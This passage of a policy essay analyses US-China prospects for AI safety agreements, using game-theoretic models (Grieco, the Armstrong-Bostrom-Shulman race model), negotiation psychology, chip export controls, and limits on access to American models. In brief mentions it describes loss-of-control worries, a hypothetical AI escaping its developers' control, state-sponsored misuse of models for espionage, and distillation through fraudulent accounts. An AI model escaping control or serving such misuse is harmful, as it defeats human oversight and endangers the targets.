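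These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because an agreement between two governments needs no UN body. An American president could sign a deal with China and still call global governance a globalist scheme. Trump spoke to the General Assembly only two days before receiving Xi in Washington. But the American position does seem to rule out a treaty with an international inspectorate, which is how many people imagine a verified limit would work. An agreement this administration could accept would probably have to rely on each country's own agencies to verify compliance.

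American officials have also been willing to set AI rules for other countries. CSIS notes that an executive order on AI exports aims for worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the heads of AI companies and the administration discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards at the G7 meeting in June 2026. American officials seem to object to who makes the rules at least as much as to having rules.

 

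The clearest example is a letter that the State Department drafted in the summer of 2026 to 35 countries that had signed an American statement on AI opportunity in June. The draft, which Reuters saw and described in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), warned them that they could not belong to both the American-led coalition and China's. Kazakhstan, which has minerals that chipmakers need, was the only country known to have joined both. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) reports that the letter was still unsent on 17 August, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of settled policy.

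A month later Bessent told Axios that the United States hoped to avoid a "bifurcation of our two systems". The letter would have encouraged such a split. Perhaps the Treasury and the State Department disagreed. Or, as Werbach's account suggests, the administration may regard the present split as temporary and expect the world, including China, to end up using American technology. An official who believed this could sincerely oppose a lasting split while telling other countries to choose a side.

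At home, the administration has moved away from its own plan. In July 2025 it promised to remove red tape and leave release decisions to developers. By the summer of 2026 it had a secret framework for frontier models and had forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models for weeks. American officials are evidently willing to restrain American companies when a model worries them enough. But they have done so alone and asked China for nothing in return.

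### Three American views of talks with China

Americans who doubt that a deal is possible have different reasons, and each reason calls for a different answer.

Some think that China would cheat, or would sign an agreement without meaning it. Ryan Fedasiuk, who considers China's concern about safety a performance, is close to this view. Bessent made a related prediction when he said the Chinese "won't pause", but he expects China to refuse a limit rather than break one. Better verification would answer the worry about cheating, but it would do little to reassure someone who expects China to refuse.

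Trump and Kratsios mainly object that rules would slow the leading country. Inspections cannot resolve this objection, because it would apply even if China were completely honest. A narrow limit might resolve it if the burden on American companies were small. One example is a ban on publishing the weights of models that fail a bioweapons test, since the leading American developers already mostly keep their best models closed.

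Treasury secretary Bessent told the Economic Club of New York on 23 June 2026 that the biggest risk in AI was "China getting ahead of us", which he ranked above safety and job losses. He argued that China was willing to discuss AI only because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On this view, talks are useful, but only from a position of strength. Anthropic makes a similar case for a large American lead, but puts more weight on safety.

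The claim that American policy assumes talks are pointless does not fit any of these people well. Even Bessent, who expects China not to pause, told Axios in September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" and that the talks would cover both open- and closed-weight models. If he thought the talks were useless, he would have had little reason to include open weights, an issue on which American technology companies have a good deal to lose.

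The claim was more plausible when people began making it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from mid-2025, argues that Washington had adopted zero-sum thinking and that American policy would keep blocking an international safety regime, which could not work without China. That was a fair reading at the time, and the American plan published soon afterwards did not disprove it. The incident channel has since weakened the argument, but one could reasonably reply that a regime needs limits and that Washington has not offered any.

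American officials may also value the AI talks partly because they could help secure a trade deal. Bessent handles trade with China as well as AI, and the September meetings in New York covered AI, tariffs and rare earths together. Curi and Caputo report that the administration had flatly rejected calls from AI companies to slow down, and Bessent's statement did not reverse that position.

### China's proposals since the plan

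For several years, China has presented itself as the open and cooperative AI power. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 criticised unnamed countries for "forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping countries to develop AI. The group behind the resolution consists of 80 countries and UN bodies, and China co-chairs it with Zambia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

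The most ambitious proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang suggested such a body at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025). A year later 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed an agreement to create it, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported.

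WAICO is an organisation based on a treaty, which is more than most AI diplomacy has produced. But the spokesman said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries. Training engineers in poorer countries is worthwhile, but it has almost nothing to do with stopping the release of a dangerous model. WAICO might one day host talks about limits, though it would be an awkward venue if Washington regards membership as siding with China.

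Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and to get developing countries to adopt Chinese technology. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' reactions to the 2026 conference, she wanted to see a broader range of members before believing WAICO had momentum. Nine more countries had joined by November.

China's official language on AI safety has become stronger. In 2025 the government published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which mentions "catastrophic risks" and distinguishes flaws inside a model from harm caused by people misusing it. Xi drew on this distinction in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. He said that AI must always remain under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi 2026, *Full text*).

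Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, thinks this was the first time Xi had specifically mentioned loss of control of AI, but is not sure that Chinese leaders mean what Western safety researchers mean by it. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that Chinese officials use the phrase for several things, including a state's control over technology and the control of industrial machines. Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher, also warns against reading too much into Xi's call for emergency response systems. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with the content models produce.

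Xi's support for open models is equally hard to interpret. The speech contained one line encouraging open source, which some observers took as a decision to keep publishing open models whatever the risk. Sheehan points out that the 2023 initiative had a very similar line, and would have expected a firmer endorsement from a fully committed leadership. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) traces the wording to a 2017 plan, written before modern chatbots, and concludes that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

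What Chinese officials have allowed is a better guide to their view of the risk than Xi's speech. Webster notes that the government could stop any Chinese company from publishing weights, so officials cannot have thought the risk from models such as Kimi K3 unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to K3.1 Pro, the world's most capable open-weight model, which Moonshot published in November, more than three months after Xi spoke about loss of control. Schaefer had expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could publish. That may still happen, but the speech did not prevent the release of K3.1 Pro.

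### The fear of being fixed in second place

Chinese leaders also have a reason to distrust limits on AI in general. In his speech, Xi asked countries to avoid "creating new historical injustice in AI". Sheehan connects the phrase to the official account of China's "Century of Humiliation", in which foreign powers could bully China because it had missed the industrial revolution. A government that teaches this history will be wary of promising to slow down during what it considers another industrial revolution, especially if the country in the lead asks it to.

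In September 2026 several American AI leaders called for a coordinated slowdown. Curi and Caputo report that China's foreign ministry objected and warned against "fear-mongering". The Trump administration had rejected the idea because of the race with China. Both governments therefore opposed a slowdown, each for reasons closely tied to the other country.

American officials have given China grounds for suspicion. Reuters reported that the draft letter to 35 countries was meant to starve China of resources, and *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, called it "a typical zero-sum geopolitical maneuver". Bessent's argument for talks is not much more reassuring to Beijing. If the United States negotiates only so long as it stays ahead, Chinese officials can expect any deal it offers to keep it ahead.

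Bessent may also be wrong about why China talks. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more forthcoming as the models approached the frontier. If so, the narrowing gap has made China more interested in safety, and widening it could reduce that interest. Lu adds that the shift may be opportunistic, a way to look responsible to foreign customers. Bessent could also point to the Geneva talks of 2024, where Chinese officials came hoping for relief from export controls, which only a country that is ahead can offer. The evidence is too mixed to support waiting for a bigger lead before negotiating.

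How much the fear should matter depends on the kind of limit. If both countries froze their total computing power for AI at today's level, the United States would permanently have roughly nine times as much as China. Chinese officials would be right to see that as a promise to stay second. Setting the same cap for both countries on the size of any single training run would work differently, because American companies would reach the cap first and Chinese companies could catch up.

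A pre-release safety test would not lock either country into its current position, because a developer whose model failed could improve it and try again. If the test covered only open-weight models, it would affect China more, and China could ask in return for something like the same test on closed models that American companies sell abroad. The United States would then lose some of the freedom that Trump has promised to protect, but much less than it would under a slowdown.

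## Experiments and models of zero-sum bargaining

When people call the contest over AI zero-sum, they may mean that the payoffs really are zero-sum, that the two governments believe they are, or that leaders say so to please people at home. If the payoffs are zero-sum, negotiating is pointless. If the governments are mistaken, they may be missing a deal that both would like, and better information might change their minds. Leaders who talk about winning a race mainly to please people at home might still sign a deal they could present as a win.

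### Grieco's formula for relative gains

The political scientist Joseph Grieco explained how a government could have good reason to refuse a deal that makes it better off. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Grieco expressed a government's satisfaction with a deal as:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the government's gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is how much the government cares about the difference between them. A government with a k of zero cares only about its own gain.

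Suppose a deal would be worth 4 to the United States and 6 to China, and no deal would be worth 0 to both. American satisfaction with the deal is then 4 − k(6 − 4), or 4 − 2k, where k measures how much the United States minds China gaining more. If k is 1, satisfaction is 2 and the United States accepts. If k is 3, satisfaction is −2 and the United States refuses, even though the deal would have left it 4 better off. The decision changes at k = 2. Both countries would accept a deal worth 5 to each at any k, because neither would gain more than the other.

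A wary government can therefore accept some deals, but fewer. With a k of 2, it needs at least two-thirds of what its rival gets, and with a k of 9, at least nine-tenths. Negotiators can make a deal acceptable to it by evening out the gains. In the example, a Chinese concession of one unit to the United States would be enough.

Gains are harder to even out when nobody can measure them, and nobody knows what a safety test for open-weight models would be worth to either country. If American officials thought a deal was worth 4 to America and 6 to China, and Chinese officials thought the reverse, both might refuse it even though it was really worth 5 to each.

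In the extreme case, each government cares only about how much more it gets than the other. American satisfaction is then V − W, and Chinese satisfaction is W − V. These always add up to zero, so no deal can leave both governments better off. Even the 5–5 deal leaves each at 0, the same as with no deal. This assumption is much stronger than an ordinary concern for relative gains, which still allows any deal that is even enough.

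The formula also explains why a government might accept a loss to hold a rival back. A measure that reduced the United States' payoff by 1 and China's by 4 would give the United States a satisfaction of −1 + 3k, which is positive whenever k is above one-third.

Grieco thought that governments care about the difference because they want to survive and no higher authority protects them, so they watch for any loss of relative strength. An Open University course on China and the United States also quotes Kenneth Waltz, who argued that even large gains for both sides will not produce cooperation while each "fears how the other will use its increased capabilities".

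Members of the public also seem to care about relative gains, but less so when the rival stands to lose. *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* (Yeung and Quek 2022) reports a survey experiment conducted during the US-China trade war. Respondents wanted their own country to gain more when both stood to gain from trade, but concern for the other country's losses offset this preference when it stood to lose. In Grieco's terms, k was positive while the rival was gaining but had little effect once the rival was losing. People may be less concerned about a rival's losses when negotiating over weapons than over trade.

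### When relative gains matter most

Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco in 1991. Snidal accepted that concern for relative gains can prevent cooperation between two rivals, but showed that it matters much less if there are more than two rivals or if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither cheated than if both did. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) gives an example in which each player loses 15 over three rounds of mutual cheating but would have lost only 3 over three rounds of cooperation.

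Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma depends on which danger the governments want to control. A government that thought an untested model might escape its control would want to test the model whatever its rival did, so it would have no temptation to cheat, and concern for relative gains would do little to prevent an agreement. But AI hacking tools do present a real prisoner's dilemma, because each government would like to keep its own while the other gives them up.

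The number of competitors is less encouraging. The United States and China hold most of the world's frontier computing power, so they are close to the two-rival case in which Snidal thinks Grieco is right. With several strong competitors, a government that refused a slightly uneven deal with one of them could fall behind all the others. In experiments, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that people about to negotiate with one opponent were more likely than those about to negotiate in a group of three to assume that any gain for the other side would be their loss. This is a modest argument for bringing other countries into the talks.

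Robert Powell also replied in 1991, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, that the argument was less about what governments want than about the conditions they face. According to E-IR's summary, when fighting would do little damage, a government has to worry that its rival will use its gains against it later, so cooperation is unlikely. When fighting would do great damage, extra gains are harder to turn into a threat, and cooperation becomes feasible.

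Nuclear weapons would make a war between the United States and China extremely destructive, which by Powell's reasoning should make it easier for them to accept uneven gains. But according to The Cairo Review, some American officials believe that the first country to build AI with general human-level ability will have a "decisive strategic advantage". If that were true, a small lead today could become permanent dominance, and a very high k would be sensible. The essay warns that the belief is dangerous even if it is false, because a government that thought its rival was close to building such AI might attack the rival's data centres.

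### A model of the race to build AI

Grieco's formula says nothing about how a race affects safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of this:

1. Each team has some skill at building AI, between 0 and a maximum called µ. It also chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
2. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is its skill minus its level of safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
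3. The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.
4. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to everyone else. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with an e of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its expected payoff would then be about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than d/e. The leader can choose a level of d/e without being overtaken, but would lose the race if it were any more cautious.

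With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Either halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises the safety level to 0.4. The model therefore supports Anthropic's view that a larger American lead would allow more caution. But if the measures that doubled the lead also doubled the enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

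What the teams know also matters. For two teams and a µ of 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

It is safest for teams not to know their own or each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take extra risks. If two governments tell each other how capable their best models are, they may discover that the race is closer than they thought, so diplomats would do better to exchange methods for making models safe. But Armstrong and colleagues admit that secrecy about capability can also hinder trust, which an agreement may need.

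Even at an enmity of 1, the game is not zero-sum, because nobody gets the prize if there is a disaster. When neither team knows anyone's skill, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance that its AI works, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, but the AI would always work, and the expected payoff would double to 0.5. Both teams could therefore want an agreement to choose complete safety, despite their enmity.

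The benefit is less equal when both teams know who is ahead. At an enmity of 1, the team that is behind gets 0 whether the leader's AI works or causes a disaster, so it has no reason to give up anything to make the leader more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, it gets 0.5 if the leader succeeds, so it has a reason to help. China's interest in an agreement may therefore depend partly on what Chinese leaders think would happen to China if the United States succeeded. American officials probably weaken that interest when they promise to dominate the world's AI.

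The model is very simplified, as its creators say. It has one race with one winner, and both sides feel the same enmity. Real companies release new models every few months, so a team that is behind can catch up. The model also omits the misuse of open weights, where the harm depends little on who built AI first.

### Negotiators who assume a fixed pie

Even if an agreement could help both countries, their negotiators might not notice. Psychologists have tested whether people notice such agreements by having them negotiate over several issues at once, with points for each outcome. The points are set so that some outcomes are better for both sides than meeting halfway on every issue.

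Suppose, for example, that the United States and China are negotiating how strictly to test Chinese open-weight models and the closed models that American companies sell abroad, each on a scale of 0 to 10. The United States gains 3 points for every step of strictness on the open models and loses 1 for every step on the closed ones. China gains 3 for every step on the closed models and loses 1 for every step on the open ones. If they settle on 5 for both, each side gets 15 − 5, or 10 points. If they settle on 10 for both, each gets 30 − 10, or 20.

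Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most people began by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who worked out what the other side wanted earned more, especially if they did so early. Most of the learning happened in the first few minutes.

People can miss a shared interest even when neither side would have to concede anything. Thompson ran a simulation in which pairs negotiated eight issues and both sides had the same preference on two of them. *The Mythical Fixed Pie* (Bazerman, 2003) reports that 39% of the pairs failed to choose the outcome they both wanted on at least one of those two issues. Those who did choose it often thought they had beaten the other side. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that such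 agreements, which leave both sides worse off than they could have been, are common.

Zero-sum beliefs may also keep people from negotiating at all. *The fear of conflict leads people to systematically avoid potentially valuable zero-sum situations* describes a survey of 205 MBA students in which those with stronger zero-sum beliefs were more apprehensive about starting a negotiation. The correlation was 0.21, so the beliefs accounted for only about 4% of the variation in apprehension.

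These experiments give some support to early, exploratory talks, because people learn most about the other side soon after they start talking. They also show that people often overlook shared gains, but the experimenters had built those gains in, so the results don't show that a negotiation over AI contains any. The race model is better evidence that it does, provided that the danger of a shared disaster is real.

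### Offers from an adversary

People also judge an offer by who makes it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation. Bazerman describes a 1990 study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people about an arms reduction proposal by the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but let one group think the American president, Ronald Reagan, had made it.

| Supposed author | Favours the Soviet Union | Favours both equally | Favours the United States |
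|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbachev | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Reagan | 27% | 45% | 27% |

In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) tested reactive devaluation in a live conflict by showing Israeli Jews a real Israeli peace plan. Respondents who thought the plan was Palestinian liked it less than those who knew it came from their own government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both liked a real Palestinian plan less when they thought it came from the other side. Arabs and hawkish Jews also thought a proposal from Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people, but dovish Jews did not.

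Maoz and McCauley surveyed 550 Israeli Jewish adults in 2002 for *Psychological correlates of support for compromise*. Those with a zero-sum view of the conflict, who thought any improvement for Palestinians must come at Israel's expense, were more opposed to compromise. The survey cannot show which attitude caused the other.

Suspicion of an adversary's offer can be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. If Beijing quickly accepted a cap on the size of training runs, American officials would be right to ask whether Chinese companies had found a way to get the same results from several smaller runs, but it would be a mistake to reject the cap without checking.

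Bazerman suggests making several offers at once, all equally good for the side that makes them. The other side's reactions show what it cares about, even if it rejects all of them. This might suit the AI talks, in which neither government trusts the other's account of what it wants. Making several offers would also make it harder to dismiss them all as a trick.

### How Americans and Chinese judge each other

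Much of the distrust between the two countries is about each other's intentions. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, explains that a greedy rival and a frightened one call for different policies. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by showing strength. But showing strength to a frightened state can make it more frightened, so that it arms itself too and both end up less safe. This security dilemma is especially hard to escape if each side thinks its own actions are obviously defensive.

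Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found this way of thinking among both publics, more strongly among Chinese respondents. They also tested a popular remedy, having people consider the situation from the other country's point of view. This changed the policies people supported, but often towards escalation. The remedy can backfire when people feel the other side threatens their identity or goals.

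This result would have surprised many scholars and politicians. JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* notes that the last two Democratic administrations' foreign policy was influenced by the hope that understanding the other side brings cooperation. A possible explanation for the result is that Americans who think hard about Beijing's point of view may conclude that it does want to overtake the United States. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a review of research on how Americans and Chinese think, also warns that taking the other side's perspective can amplify conflict. However, *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025) reanalysed data from surveys and experiments in the two countries and found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, while nationalism increased it.

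Reassuring facts don't seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025) surveyed people in both countries in early 2020 and mid-2023, prompting them to think about four things that should in theory reduce each side's fear: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the two countries' economic ties, nuclear weapons, and the fact that each side frightens the other. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat.

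An agreement that relied on goodwill would therefore be fragile. A wiser one would set limits that each government could check, so that both could accept it despite their suspicion of each other.

### From survey respondents to governments

Few of the people in these experiments had ever negotiated for a government, and no experiment has studied Xi or Trump. The students were playing for points, and survey respondents faced no consequences for careless answers. Diplomats have months to prepare, intelligence reports to read and colleagues to correct them.

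Still, officials may not be very different from everyone else. Kertzer combined the results of 162 experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists exaggerate the differences between the two. In three large experiments, Kertzer and colleagues also found that groups were just as prone to reactive devaluation and similar biases as individuals. In a later experiment, groups started with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived.

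Caleb Pomeroy's *The Damocles Delusion* reports experiments in which feeling powerful made people see more threats. Pomeroy also analysed American foreign policy documents from the Cold War and found that officials writing in private saw more of a threat from the Soviet Union and China when they had a stronger sense of American power. This is a problem for the argument that the United States should build a big lead before negotiating, because a bigger lead might make American officials feel more threatened by China and less willing to make a deal.

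The evidence about Chinese leaders is weaker. Politburo members do not answer surveys, and the Politburo's recent records are secret. Ordinary Chinese respondents may also be careful about what they tell a stranger about politics. The experiments are a reasonable guide to mistakes that either government could make, but they cannot show how often governments make them or whether either would do so over AI.

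### Zero-sum talk at home

Leaders may talk about winning because they fear that a compromise would look weak. In 2015, Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about concessions in a territorial dispute and tested five ways their leaders might explain them. Four of the explanations raised approval, including the harm that conflict would do to China's development and mediation by the United Nations. Approval fell when the leader backed down because of American military threats. By analogy, China's leaders would find it easier to limit open-weight models as part of their own safety policy than as a concession to American pressure.

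Both governments might claim victory. Quek and John Koo (2024) tested such claims during the trade war and found some that reduced the political damage to the Chinese government from backing down. But the same claims from the American government could undo this benefit, even if the United States was the one backing down. If Trump boasted that China had surrendered on AI, Xi would find it harder to keep the deal.

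American politicians may also overestimate how much opposition they would face. Kertzer and colleagues (2026) compared surveys of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public, and found that the elites thought the public was more inward-looking than it was.

Some people also benefit from sustaining zero-sum beliefs. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) models how such beliefs spread. In the model, accurate beliefs replace inaccurate ones when people meet at random, but inaccurate beliefs can survive when people mix mainly with those who agree with them. Leaders can benefit from keeping such groups together. The less American and Chinese AI experts meet, the more likely inaccurate beliefs are to survive.

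### How rivalry can help a deal

Rivalry can also be a reason to agree. During the Cold War, Congressman Floyd Spence argued that the Soviet Union would accept an arms treaty only if it was in Soviet interests, in which case "it can't be in our best interest". Bazerman quotes this as an example of the fixed-pie mistake. Spence's argument would rule out every treaty, yet the two governments signed arms limitation agreements in 1972 and 1979. They were still rivals, and each had good reason to fear what the other would build without a limit.

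The race model shows why fear can have this effect. In the earlier example, two teams do not know anyone's skill and µ is 1. At an enmity of 0.5, they already choose complete safety, so a safety agreement would add nothing. An agreement to be completely safe would raise each team's expected payoff from 0.42 to 0.63 at an enmity of 0.75, and from 0.25 to 0.50 at an enmity of 1. More hostile teams gain more from an agreement because they would otherwise have cut more corners.

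Hostile rivals would also have more reason to cheat. At an enmity of 1, a team that knew its rival was keeping the agreement would do best by cutting its safety to about 0.82. This would raise its expected payoff only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.54, but would reduce the honest team's to 0.33. A government might therefore refuse to sign without good verification, even if it thought its rival had little to gain by cheating. Less hostile rivals could accept weaker verification.

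Some advantages, however, are exclusive, and better communication will not turn them into shared gains. Bazerman concedes that people sometimes compete for a fixed prize, as in a sports match or a negotiation over price alone. Two countries cannot both have military superiority over each other, and a secret flaw in a rival's software is worth much less once the rival knows about it.

Negotiators would do better to leave such advantages out of the talks, at least at first, and begin with dangers from third parties, such as amateurs using open-weight models to make a pathogen.

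## American limits on China's access to chips and models

The American lead in chips is one of these exclusive advantages, but negotiators can't easily leave it out of the talks because the American government keeps changing the rules that protect it. The government has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022, and in 2026 it began to restrict access to some American models too. These limits may give the United States something to trade for Chinese restraint, but they may also convince Beijing that American talk of safety is a way of holding China back.

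### How the chip controls work

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the best ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. The US government claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so it can demand a licence even for shipments that never enter the United States. It also restricts sales of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for China to produce substitutes. With less computing power, Chinese developers should take longer to match each new American model.

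The Cairo Review traces the policy to researchers who wanted to prevent anyone from misusing AI. In 2022 the Biden administration turned their idea into controls aimed mainly at China, and later extended them to more chips, machines and companies. In April 2025 the Trump administration also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

Trump then changed course. After meeting Xi that autumn, he said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20. The details came in January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had normally refused such licences. It now considers each application individually, on several conditions:

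- The chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of how many calculations it does per second and how precise they are. The H200 scores about 15,800.
- Shipments of the chip to China cannot exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that it does not rent the chips to an organisation the United States has banned.

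TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must go to the United States first to meet the testing condition. They incur a 25% tariff there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Developers who buy Nvidia's chips also write software for them, which makes it harder to switch to Huawei's later.

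### Why China buys so few H200s

Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, but that there had been a "paucity of orders". He also said that China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Chinese companies want more H200s than their orders suggest. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence allowed up to 100,000, most of which had to stay outside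 the mainland.

The stockpile in Hong Kong is large by Chinese standards. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H200, so the stockpile has at least four-fifths of the computing power of all the chips Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make this year. Chinese officials are giving up a great deal of computing power so that Chinese chipmakers will have customers. They have made some exceptions for training, but want companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

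Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in Malaysia. American controls on physical exports did not cover such rentals, because the customer uses the chip over the internet and never takes delivery of it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, and a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, made the issue more urgent. US officials suspect Megaspeed of also diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang,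 2026).

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs the licence.

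The licensing threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s, or less than 1% of the capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Chips at different sites count together if the sites are networked to work as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies at this scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

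The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. It exempts both American companies that file monthly reports and the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Officials will review licence applications case by case, so how much rented capacity Chinese companies lose depends on how many licences the officials grant.

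### Access to American models

American limits extended from chips to models in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. MacCarthy and Schonander report that this group grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused.

There were good reasons to refuse. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and in November 2025 Anthropic had accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its models for espionage. China still had some protection after the refusal. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that China benefits whenever the makers of globally used software patch their products. But those patches don't protect the home-grown software that Beijing has encouraged its companies to adopt.

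Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards, on 9 June. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the safeguards were partly meant to stop America's adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips. Limits on models can therefore also help preserve America's lead in chips.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Presumably it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander.

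The order applied to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries, so it is weak evidence of American policy towards China in particular. But it gives Chinese companies a reason not to depend on American models, and they have no published standard for predicting the next such order. Morrison Foerster notes that the November chip rule even abolished an export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created.

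### Training on American models' outputs

Distillation lets Chinese developers train their own models on a closed American model's answers to a large number of questions, without obtaining its weights. American developers forbid this in their terms of service. Anthropic and OpenAI also do not sell access in China, so a Chinese company would have to go through a reseller or open accounts under false names.

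In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April the White House accused Chinese entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's embassy in Washington replied that the United States was suppressing Chinese companies without justification, and that China takes intellectual property seriously. Other defenders of the Chinese companies say that distillation is a common technique, and that American developers trained their own models on other people's writing without asking.

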